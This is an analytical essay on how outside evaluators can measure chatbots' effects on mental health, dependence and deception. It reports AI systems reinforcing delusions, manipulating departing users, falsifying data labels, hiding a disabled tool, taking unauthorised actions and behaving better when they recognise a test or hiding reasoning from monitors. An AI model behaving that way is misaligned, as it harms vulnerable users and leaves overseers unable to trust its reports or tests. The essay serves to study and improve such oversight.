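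Transluce created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. Automated judges scored the conversations, which averaged about 20 messages, for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user to reach another person. More than 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours, half of which have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are more exploratory. Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, so it could compare models directly, which nobody can do with real conversations.

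A language model simulating a suicidal user may not write the way a real one does. Axios' *Study* (2026) describes how Transluce adjusted its simulated users to match real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce has since published a dataset on how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Other researchers can build on the dataset, but only the two companies can check it against the original chats.

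The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they pointed users towards human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions or mania in 2 to 36 per cent of simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Chinese models did worse overall and rarely directed users to other people, according to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before*.

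Most of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. A user who says outright that she wants to die will probably get a message of concern and a hotline number. If she instead asks for a short story about a suicide in circumstances much like her own, the model may write it. Some models also helped with farewell notes. Axios adds that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, so a judge that only looked for a hotline number would pass some dangerous answers.

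These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they are not rates among real users, because Transluce chose hard cases. The conversations were also short, whereas Allan Brooks, the Canadian recruiter whose delusion lasted three weeks, exchanged more than a million words with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed the whole log with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. This suggests that automated judges can detect such a spiral, but to prevent harm, someone has to run them on the conversation and act on the result.

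### The app and the programming interface

Most testers reach a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it thousands of messages. The public uses an app, which may add its own instructions, filters and memory of earlier chats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare the two. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the app, apart from the banners that direct users to crisis resources.

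Other researchers have found larger differences between the API and the app. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), research assistants pasted a simulated user's messages into ChatGPT and graded each reply. The study compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the app, and it referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app than through the API. Another audit, by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), found ChatGPT's app safer than its API.

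These results could all be right, since they concern different models at different times. Even through the same API, a model's behaviour can change quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive on one set of prompts. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, the ratio was roughly reversed.

Differences between the app and the API matter for Transluce's comparison of old and new models, because it could test the older ones only through the API. If GPT-4o behaved worse there than in the app, Transluce's figures exaggerate how much ChatGPT has improved for its users. The improvement is probably real, though, because Kirgis and colleagues tested both models in the app and still found three times as much negative behaviour in GPT-4o as in GPT-5.

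They also found that an average can hide how a model's behavior changes over a long conversation. In the app, the two models referred users to sources of help about equally often overall. But GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's increased until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is safer for someone whose delusion grows during the conversation.

In one conversation, the simulated user kept chatting with GPT-5 as it reported phoning a crisis line, then being in an ambulance, then reaching hospital. GPT-5 replied encouragingly. Few real patients would behave like this, and such unrealistic behaviour may also let a model recognise that it is being tested.

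### How far to trust an automated judge

ImpactBench, led by the MIT Media Lab, covers much more than mental health. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures drawn from 26 benchmarks. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations, six per measure for each model. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1 per cent. They were often good at emotional support and often weak at helping users to learn for themselves.

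ImpactBench measures how models tend to behave, not how they affect users. The gap between the best and worst models was 38.6 points for avoiding harm but only 15.9 for being helpful. Rankings also shifted with the user's age and the weight given to each measure, so a model's overall rank is a poor guide to whether it encourages dependence.

Experts reviewed some of the automated judge's decisions, and the majority of them agreed with it in 83.3 per cent of cases. Two raters who guessed would also agree sometimes, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. Their figure of 0.667 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half the cases:

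κ = (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.667.

The judge therefore achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. Human graders do not necessarily do better. Kirgis and colleagues found that two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at only 0.41, and that each grader agreed more closely with the automated judge than with the other grader. Much of the disagreement may come from definitions too vague for any person or automated judge to apply consistently.

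Even a good judge can give misleading results when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 10,000 conversations contain an attempt to make the user feel guilty for leaving. The judge catches 90 per cent of these attempts (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of the other conversations (its specificity).

| | Guilt present | Guilt absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
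| **Judge clears it** | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| **Total** | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flags, 980 (about 85 per cent) are false. A tester who reported the share of flagged conversations would put the rate at 11.6 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. If the company then halved the behaviour, the flagged share would fall only to 10.8 per cent, so the improvement would be easy to miss.

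A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct the total, but a small mistake in those rates can produce a large error in the result. If the tester assumed a specificity of 90 per cent and it was really 89, the corrected rate would be 3.2 per cent, more than one and a half times the true rate. It is safer to have people read the flagged conversations and a sample of the rest.

In a stress test where half the conversations contained the behaviour, only 10 per cent of the same judge's flags would be false. A judge that experts have approved on difficult simulated cases may therefore still be unfit for searching a company's ordinary chat records.

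### Experiments and surveys with real people

Short experiments tend to favour chatbots. In Harvard Thinking's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School says that people feel less lonely after talking to a caring chatbot. This happened repeatedly over a week, and the loneliest people benefited most, but they did not start the next day any less lonely. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, replied that such relief suggests an addictive technology. A nightly phone call to a friend could also produce this pattern. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether people can stop and what they give up to continue.

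Longer trials have given mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one in which 183 people chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, but a trial that size could easily miss a small effect.

OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomised trial in 2025. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that the heaviest users finished it lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The trial randomised the kind of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much they talked. The result about heavy use, like a survey finding, therefore can't show whether the use caused these outcomes.

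*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by taking AI away. The researchers recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked ChatGPT accounts for messages sent when participants were supposed to abstain. Participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

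People who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also met more people face to face, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Their mood and general well-being did not change significantly. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

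This is the best causal evidence so far that ordinary chatbot use can displace human contact, but the effect is small and other explanations remain possible. Participants knew whether they were giving up AI for one day or two weeks, and may have expected the longer break to do them good. About 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this difference and got similar results.

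The trial also provides little evidence about severe dependence. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could join, which probably excluded many of those who would find it hardest to stop. Of the people in the two-week group who finished the trial, nearly one in five broke the rules at least once. Some may have done so because they were dependent, and others for practical reasons such as a work deadline.

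The longest study of companion apps is observational. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to confide in them more and use them more for companionship at the second survey. People who were heavily engaged at the second survey reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

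That fits the idea that chatbots displace friends, but Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they could not establish which came first. A user whose friends had moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to Character.AI more, without the app causing any of it. The 63 per cent who did not return may also differ from those who did. Someone who had got over an attachment to the app might not want to answer questions about it, and neither might someone in crisis.

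### Companion apps and the goodbye

Researchers can test one possible cause of dependence much more quickly, by saying goodbye to the chatbot and checking whether its reply is manipulative. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and his colleagues had a GPT model chat with companion apps as if it were a person. After four replies from the app, they sent a natural farewell, such as saying it was time to head out. They collected 200 responses to these farewells from each of six platforms, and two people sorted the manipulative ones into six types.

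In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas told Karpas (2026) that five of the most popular apps responded manipulatively to goodbyes nearly 40 per cent of the time. Some responses implied that leaving would hurt the app, some ignored the goodbye, and others described physically holding the user back. The apps had exchanged only a few messages with a stranger, so manipulation does not require a long relationship. The test can't show whether the apps become more insistent after weeks of conversation.

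The researchers also found that people stayed longer and sent more messages after a manipulative reply. Guilt and coercion worked less well than making users curious by hinting that they were about to miss something, perhaps because people recognise heavy-handed pressure and resist it. A tester who counted only guilt-inducing replies would overlook the most effective tactic. A company could switch from guilt to curiosity and score better on that test while keeping its users for longer.

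The study provides good evidence of propensity and of an immediate effect, but a few extra minutes of chatting do not amount to dependence. It also gives regulators a cheap test they can run without the company's help. To find out whether these replies make people dependent, researchers would have to follow users and a comparison group for months.

### Usage records

Developers can look for these problems among their real users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff and outside co-authors, gives the full results of the company's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user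 went on to think or do.

The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others had it write their romantic messages word for word, in conversations of 50 to 100 exchanges or more.

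The automated classifier flagged fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, and it must be far more specific than the judge in the example above. But the low rate alone doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed or what share of its flags were wrong.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users chose to rate. Users rated those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favourably than usual. This supports the worry, raised by the GPT-4o update, that training on users' ratings can reward behaviour that is bad for users. Such conversations also seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people submitting ratings may have changed.

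Even this study did not measure dependence, because privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single transcripts. A user who asks Claude's permission to go to bed once may be playing a game, but one who asks every night for six months probably isn't. A company could tell these cases apart by linking conversations by account. It could also see who deletes the app and reinstalls it a day later, or whose use increases after an update.

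Linking each user's conversations would make automated judges more useful too. A judge that wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless conversations will flag about three of an ordinary user's 30 monthly conversations, so a user with 20 flags would stand out.

Outside researchers have to rely on the chat logs that users give them. Futurism describes a study of chats from people in delusional spirals, in which researchers coded 28 kinds of behaviour and found sycophancy in more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for ordinary users, which the companies are best placed to supply. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* blames the lack of knowledge largely on the companies' deliberate opacity.

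But companies cannot see everything that matters either. When a user stops writing, a company can't tell from the chats whether the user has recovered, switched to a rival or died. Still, chats can contain things that the people around a user don't know. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025, had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" she called Harry. According to NPR, neither her parents nor her human therapist knew how ill she was, and her best friend found the log, nearly 1,800 pages long, only after her death.

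### Whether simulators would help manipulators

Readers of Jacob Steinhardt's post on cognitive security objected that a good simulation of how AI affects people could also teach an AI how to affect them. One reader thought the hardest part would be designing a test that is realistic enough to detect danger but useless for training.

Steinhardt replied that the simulated users he has in mind only have to be realistic enough to make the chatbot behave as it would with a person. They do not have to predict how months of conversation would change that person; he would study that with human volunteers. Such simulations would help evaluators more than companies, because companies can already experiment on their users, while evaluators have no users to observe.

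His reply is convincing for companies like OpenAI, which had already trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings. It is less convincing for a new companion app or a propaganda office, which has few users to experiment on and would gain as much from a free simulator as an evaluator would. Transluce, which Steinhardt runs, plans to release its evaluation tools by the end of 2026 and may extend the method to manipulation and political persuasion. Simulated users are so far poor at predicting what changes real people's minds, but the danger would grow if they became good at it.

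A more likely misuse is that developers train their models to pass the test. Transluce has published its simulated users and scoring rules so that others can check its work, but a developer could use them to train a model to behave well with those 157 simulated users without improving how it treats anyone else. Transluce could guard against this by keeping some simulated users secret and replacing them regularly.

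### Evidence that would settle the matter

The most useful next study would repeat the deactivation experiment with people who may be dependent. A companion-app company would draw a random sample of its users, including the heaviest, and independent researchers would ask each how much money they would want to give up the app for a month, as economists have done with Facebook. A very high price would be a first sign of dependence. The researchers would then pay a random half of those willing to stop, and follow both groups for a year with surveys and usage records.

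If people who stopped using the chatbot saw more of their friends and felt better, it had probably been displacing something valuable. If they were lonelier and found nobody to replace it, it had been helping them, however attached they were. The clearest evidence of dependence would be people taking the money, trying to stop and failing. The researchers would need to arrange support for anyone who became distressed, and exclude those for whom stopping suddenly would be dangerous.

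To detect an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found, about 1,570 people in each group would have to complete the study. If only 37 per cent stayed for the year, as in the Character.AI survey, each group would have to start with about 4,200. Better pay and shorter surveys would probably keep more participants.

Suicide and psychosis are too rare for a trial of that size to measure the effect on them. Epidemiologists usually study rare outcomes by starting with the people affected. Researchers could identify patients admitted to hospital with a first episode of psychosis, match each with several similar people who were not admitted, and compare their chatbot use over the previous year. Someone who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot more, so the researchers would have to separate use that began before the first symptoms from use that began after them. They would need hospital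 records to date the symptoms and developers' records to date the conversations, with the patients' consent.

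## What evaluators must see to judge whether a model deceives

The same false sentence from a chatbot can have several causes. Suppose a travel assistant tells a customer that a hotel has a lift when it has only stairs. This is an error if the assistant is relying on an old listing, and sycophancy if it has noticed that she loves the hotel and is telling her what she hopes to hear. It is strategic deception if the developer rewarded the assistant for completed bookings during training and it has learned that inventing a lift leads to more bookings.

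A tester can distinguish mistaken, sycophantic and strategic assistants by changing one condition at a time. A mistaken assistant will promise every customer a lift. A sycophantic one will stop when the customer no longer sounds keen, and a strategic one will stop when it has nothing to sell. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false. The model makes the false statement under some pressure or incentive, but very probably tells the truth once researchers make the smallest change that removes it. The definition excludes statements that are true but misleading, so it would not cover an assistant that praised the hotel's pool and didn't mention the stairs.

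### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

The MASK benchmark makes this comparison across more than 1,500 examples. Testers first ask a model neutral questions to find out what it believes, then press it to say something else. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure, which include asking the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and testing whether it stands by a false statement it made earlier.

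*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) shows how the scoring works. The researchers asked the model the neutral and pressured versions of each question three times each. They treated the majority neutral answer as the model's belief, counted a lie if most of the pressured answers asserted the opposite, and dropped questions on which the model had no belief. Their retraining method halved the rate of lying in both models tested. A second language model checked 210 replies and agreed with the automated judge on 89.5 per cent. In half of the disagreements, one of the two mistook the true version for the false one, so the researchers attribute a few per cent of any lie rate to the judge.

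The answer key can also be wrong. Some tests count it as a lie when a model answers a question correctly in a harmless setting but incorrectly in a harmful one. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-examined one such dataset, built on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, using a model that had no training to refuse. This model disputed the official answer in 34 per cent of the samples labelled as lies, against 13 per cent of those labelled honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

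It is harder to decide what a model believes when it plays a character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the question of whether a persona makes the model lie, changes its beliefs or only gives it a part to act. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers a workable rule, which treats whatever the ordinary assistant says consistently in five answers, with no incentive to lie, as the model's default belief. If a companion app's character tells a user that she spent all day thinking about him, that counts as a lie under this rule because the ordinary assistant would deny it. But whether the user is deceived depends on whether he knows that he is reading fiction, which no test of the model can establish.

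### Giving a model a reason to mislead

Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for strategic deception shortly before its release in September 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the results. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. Apollo also did 20,000 control runs in which the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, and Astra falsified no labels. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels.

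The control helps to separate deception from error because explaining the consequences should not eliminate random mistakes, although a model might also take more care when told the stakes. In response to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated its false claims to a human or withheld a correction, which is further evidence against an innocent mistake. But OpenAI's summary does not explain what the model stood to gain, so readers cannot judge how strong its incentive to deceive was.

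For sycophancy, the incentive is the user's approval. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a set of 200 prompts on mathematics, physics, political science and matters of factual opinion. In each, the user mentions in passing a reason for wanting a particular answer, such as having argued for it for three years. Each is paired with a prompt that has the same question and evidence but leaves out that reason. An ordinary mistake should appear in both answers, so the difference between them measures how far the model defers to the user.

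In a simpler test, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a web search but disables the search tool. It then counts how often the model's final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. The test is easy to score because the tester knows the tool was disabled, but the message alone can't show whether the model hid the problem or overlooked it.

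### Searching real work for deception

Models may behave differently in ordinary use, so OpenAI also used records of real tasks. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each conversation up to the final turn. Both models wrote a new final turn, and an automated monitor graded the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times.

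That result is weak evidence about whether the model deceives users. The grade 3 examples OpenAI published concern unauthorised actions, such as using a password without permission. Overstating confidence or claiming success too early usually gets a lower grade. Flags at grades 1 and 2 fell from 19.46 to 13.62 per cent of tasks, and OpenAI says categories associated with deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that fell.

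Some of the improvement may not be real. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' chains of thought, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating there. The tasks also came from programmers at an AI company, so measuring how often ChatGPT deceives worried patients would require repeating the exercise on conversations with patients.

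### Evaluation awareness

Suppose a model misleads 10 per cent of real customers but never misleads anyone when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of all tests, a tester will measure a rate of 5 per cent. If it recognises 95 per cent of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5 per cent, although the model still misleads 10 per cent of customers. A measured rate near zero could therefore come from an honest model or from one that is good at recognising tests.

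Models' awareness of being tested became a practical problem in 2025. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, described a rise in this awareness from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Apollo and OpenAI then tested whether awareness changed behaviour by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such remarks. Because the researchers altered the awareness, this is better evidence of its effect than a correlation.

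The newest figures, from Apollo's tests, are higher. Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 per cent. Apollo had only three days for the tests and could see Astra's reasoning on two of them. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour, including the 0.17 per cent for falsified labels, were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

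Models can also recognise a test without saying so in their written reasoning. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed awareness 0.8 per cent of the time, while analysis of the model's internal activity put the figure at 6.5 per cent. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the later Mythos 5 also recognised tests at significant rates and did not always say so. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicated test awareness in 37 open models, the kind that a small companion-app company can download and build on. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the rate of awareness made its tests unreliable.

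Awareness of being tested does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a compliance gap of more than 1 per cent, and one by Knecht and colleagues, which found a limited effect. Anthropic also saw only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8. Awareness can even make a model look worse. When Britain's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises, the model invented identities to deceive software developers, but it often considered that the setting might be fake. The institute does not yet know whether Astra would have done the same to real people.

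These percentages are hard to compare across companies. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that the choice of model used to write the "real" conversations accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variance in such measurements and could change how models ranked.

Realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of Codex tasks, Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, far below its rate in Apollo's scenarios. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than the other model. People who test a chatbot from an ordinary account have an advantage, because a sensible conversation about a hotel looks the same whether a tester or an ordinary user starts it.

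### The ladder of access

Each kind of access answers different questions, as the table shows.

| What the evaluator sees | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Public product** | Whether the chatbot pleads with departing users, flatters them or tells them checkable falsehoods | How many users this happens to, and whether a falsehood was deliberate |
| **Programming interface** | How often it does these things in thousands of controlled conversations, and whether removing a pressure changes its answer | What the app does, which may differ, and what becomes of users |
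| **Usage records** | How common manipulation is in real chats, and which users talk more each month or leave and come back | What users do offline, and why the model behaves as it does |
| **Reasoning text and internals** | Whether the model seems to have known the truth, or recognised a test | How the tendency arose, and whether it harmed anyone |
| **Training checkpoints** | When a tendency appeared, and whether it later faded or went out of sight | What in the training caused it |
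| **Training data and reward design** | Whether training rewarded flattery, long sessions or falsehoods that raters missed | Whether the reward had that effect on the model, and what the model did to users |

Going further down the table does not always help an evaluator. For emotional dependence, usage records are more useful than everything below them, because a model's internals cannot show that a widower has stopped seeing his friends.

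Deeper access to a model matters more for judging deception. If the model's written reasoning doesn't reveal a lie, an evaluator can use a probe, a small classifier trained to read the model's internal activity, to look for signs that the model represents its own statement as false. Internal access also lets evaluators directly test the effect of evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some forms of misbehaviour increased. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have equivalent tools whenever a company's own staff use them.

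Testing a checkpoint shows how a partly trained model behaves in the evaluator's scenarios. As Apollo Research points out, it can't establish whether the model behaved that way during its actual training and was rewarded for it. Training data can show this, as well as whether the cause was one bad dataset or a pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks. A developer can delete a bad dataset, but the wider pressure would probably return in the next model.

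### Are outputs enough?

The argument for testing only outputs is that users encounter only outputs. If a companion app tells a girl that it will be lonely without her, a regulator does not need to know which training reward produced the sentence before ordering the company to stop. Outsiders can also check outputs themselves, and a company will find it harder to dismiss a finding that anyone can reproduce.

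Strategic deception is the main difficulty for this view. OpenAI compared monitors that see only a model's actions with monitors that also see its reasoning. It concluded that actions alone would reveal many highly destructive acts, but that subtle, deliberate mistakes can be hard to distinguish from honest ones. A tester with enough conversations could still vary the model's incentive to deceive and check whether its behaviour changes, but that works only if she thinks of the right incentive and the model doesn't recognise the test.

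Some supporters of deeper access argue that evaluators must see the training process itself. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This claim is too strong for conduct towards users. An evaluator who knew about GPT-4o's thumbs-up reward would still have had to talk to the model to find the flattery, since another developer might use the same signal with a smaller weight and do no harm. Flattery can also come from ordinary human ratings, without any reward that would look suspicious.

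Knowing a model's incentives is most useful for predicting how later versions will behave. An output test describes only one version, whereas a reward for longer sessions is a reason to expect trouble in the next version too. Testers can also use this knowledge to decide which incentives to vary. A sensible rule would let outsiders test outputs freely and require deeper access when a company claims that its model does not deceive deliberately, or when tests find no deception but the model often recognizes that it is being tested.

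Reading a model's reasoning may not remain enough to judge whether it deceives. OpenAI warns that if the decline it saw in Astra continues, the company would soon have much less confidence that its present monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. Evaluators who negotiate access to reasoning text today should therefore also ask for access to the model's internals.

### Trade secrets and security

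Companies have legitimate secrets, and some are easier to protect than others. Apollo distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as a model's architecture. Bulk data is fairly easy to contain because the evaluator works on the developer's computers, which limit how much can leave. Short secrets are harder to contain because an evaluator can remember them, so developers usually rely on confidentiality agreements. Knowing what the developer rewards, and by how much, would help most in judging flattery, but that information may well be a short secret.

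Evaluators can sometimes check material without seeing it by sending the developer instructions for an automated judge, for example to find training conversations in which a false statement earned a high reward. The developer runs the judge and returns the scores, perhaps with the highest-scoring examples. Apollo expects that evaluators would still need some raw data to refine their instructions. They would also have to trust the developer to run the search honestly, though a few planted examples could help them check this. Brundage and colleagues suggest two other methods: showing the most sensitive documents on site to only part of the audit team, and having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

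Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too, since they must keep some test questions hidden from developers. If neither side wants to hand over its material, both can load it into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs an agreed program and releases only the result. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, treat such measures as a condition of deeper evaluation because remote access creates risks for both evaluators and developers.

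### User privacy and the Digital Services Act

Usage records raise a different problem, because the secrets in them belong to users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and suicidal thoughts, and removing names from the records does not make them anonymous. Anyone who had read about Allan Brooks could identify him from a conversation in which a Canadian recruiter warns security agencies about the number pi.

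Evaluators can answer many questions about dependence with totals alone. An evaluator could ask how many users deleted a companion app and reinstalled it within a day, and the company could run the query and return the count. Differential privacy protects individuals further by adding random noise, so that the answer is almost equally likely whether or not any one person is in the data. In a common method, each user adds at most 1 to the count and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 ÷ ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 0.5, the noise is typically about 3, which hardly affects a count of 4,000 users but makes a count of 5 nearly useless. The method therefore suits common patterns better than rare, severe harms.

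For rare cases, somebody has to read the conversations. Researchers can ask users for permission, as Adler did with Brooks, but people who agree may differ from those who do not. Alternatively, approved researchers can read the records in a secure room without being able to copy them, which requires rules about who is allowed in.

The European Union already has such rules for social media and search engines. Under Article 40 of its Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they need the data and can protect it, and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, the company must provide access. It can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing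 it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to meet the request.

Under this arrangement, the company doesn't decide who sees the records, but they aren't open to everyone. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which under the Act include serious harm to mental well-being, so a study of dependence should qualify. The same article lets regulators require a company to explain how its algorithms are designed and tested. This suggests a sensible division of work for chatbots, in which researchers could study the usage records while a public authority examines the training rewards.

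These rules cover a chatbot only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. A companion app with 2 million users is too small, even if they use it heavily. A version for chatbots could base its threshold on the hours people spend in conversation instead. It would also need stronger privacy safeguards, because what people tell a chatbot is almost never meant for an audience, unlike much of the social media content that researchers study.

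### A comparison of shallow and deep access

Developers and evaluators could settle much of the dispute over how much access evaluators need with an experiment. A developer would train 40 small models and secretly give 20 of them a fault, and an outside body would keep the list of which ones. Some of the faulty models would flatter users, some would invent shortages to close a sale, and some would mislead users only when nothing suggested they were being tested. Separate teams would then have three weeks to find the faulty models. One team would have only the programming interface, a second would also see the models' reasoning text and internals, and a third would see all of this plus the training data and rewards.

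Twenty faulty models would be roughly enough to distinguish a team that finds 90 per cent of them from one that finds half, with the same error risks as in the persuasion calculations. The 20 sound models are needed to measure how often each team raises a false alarm, because an evaluator who has seen a suspicious reward may start to find deception where there is none. Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones, so the organisers should also include some unlabelled checkpoints from real training runs, taken before and after a problem that the developer has since confirmed.

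If the team with access only to the interface found nearly as many faults as the other teams, companies would have a good reason to keep their training data private, and charities and universities could do most of the testing. If it missed most of the deceptive models that behave well when tested, evaluators should not certify a model as honest based on its outputs alone.

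## The money, staff and standards an evaluation system needs

A company that pays for its own evaluation usually chooses the evaluator too. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that should make it fail, and an honest evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If the company hires three such evaluators, who make their mistakes independently, and publishes only the best result, it has about a 49 per cent chance of a pass (1 − 0.8³). Evaluators who notice that clients shop around also have a reason to be lenient, because strict ones lose work.

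Kalkar and colleagues cite the credit-rating agencies as a warning. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could try another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed. The government had designated these agencies, but that did not remove their incentive to give high ratings. California's SB 813 has the same weakness because it lets the state designate evaluators but leaves companies to choose among them.

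Leniency may be harder to detect in evaluations of chatbots than in credit ratings. Investors eventually find out that a credit rating was too generous when the borrower defaults, but someone who can't stop using a companion app may never learn that an evaluator passed it.

### A compulsory fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose the evaluators. Companies would pay into a common fund in advance, with fees based on the expected workload and a sliding scale for smaller firms. A fund administrator, which neither companies nor evaluators would help govern, would collect the fees and assign the evaluators.

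Licensed evaluators would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan that states the question, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee would first reject inadequate plans, then compare the prices of the rest. Its members would serve fixed terms and stand aside if they had a conflict of interest. The company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay the evaluator at agreed milestones, such as the end of data collection. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

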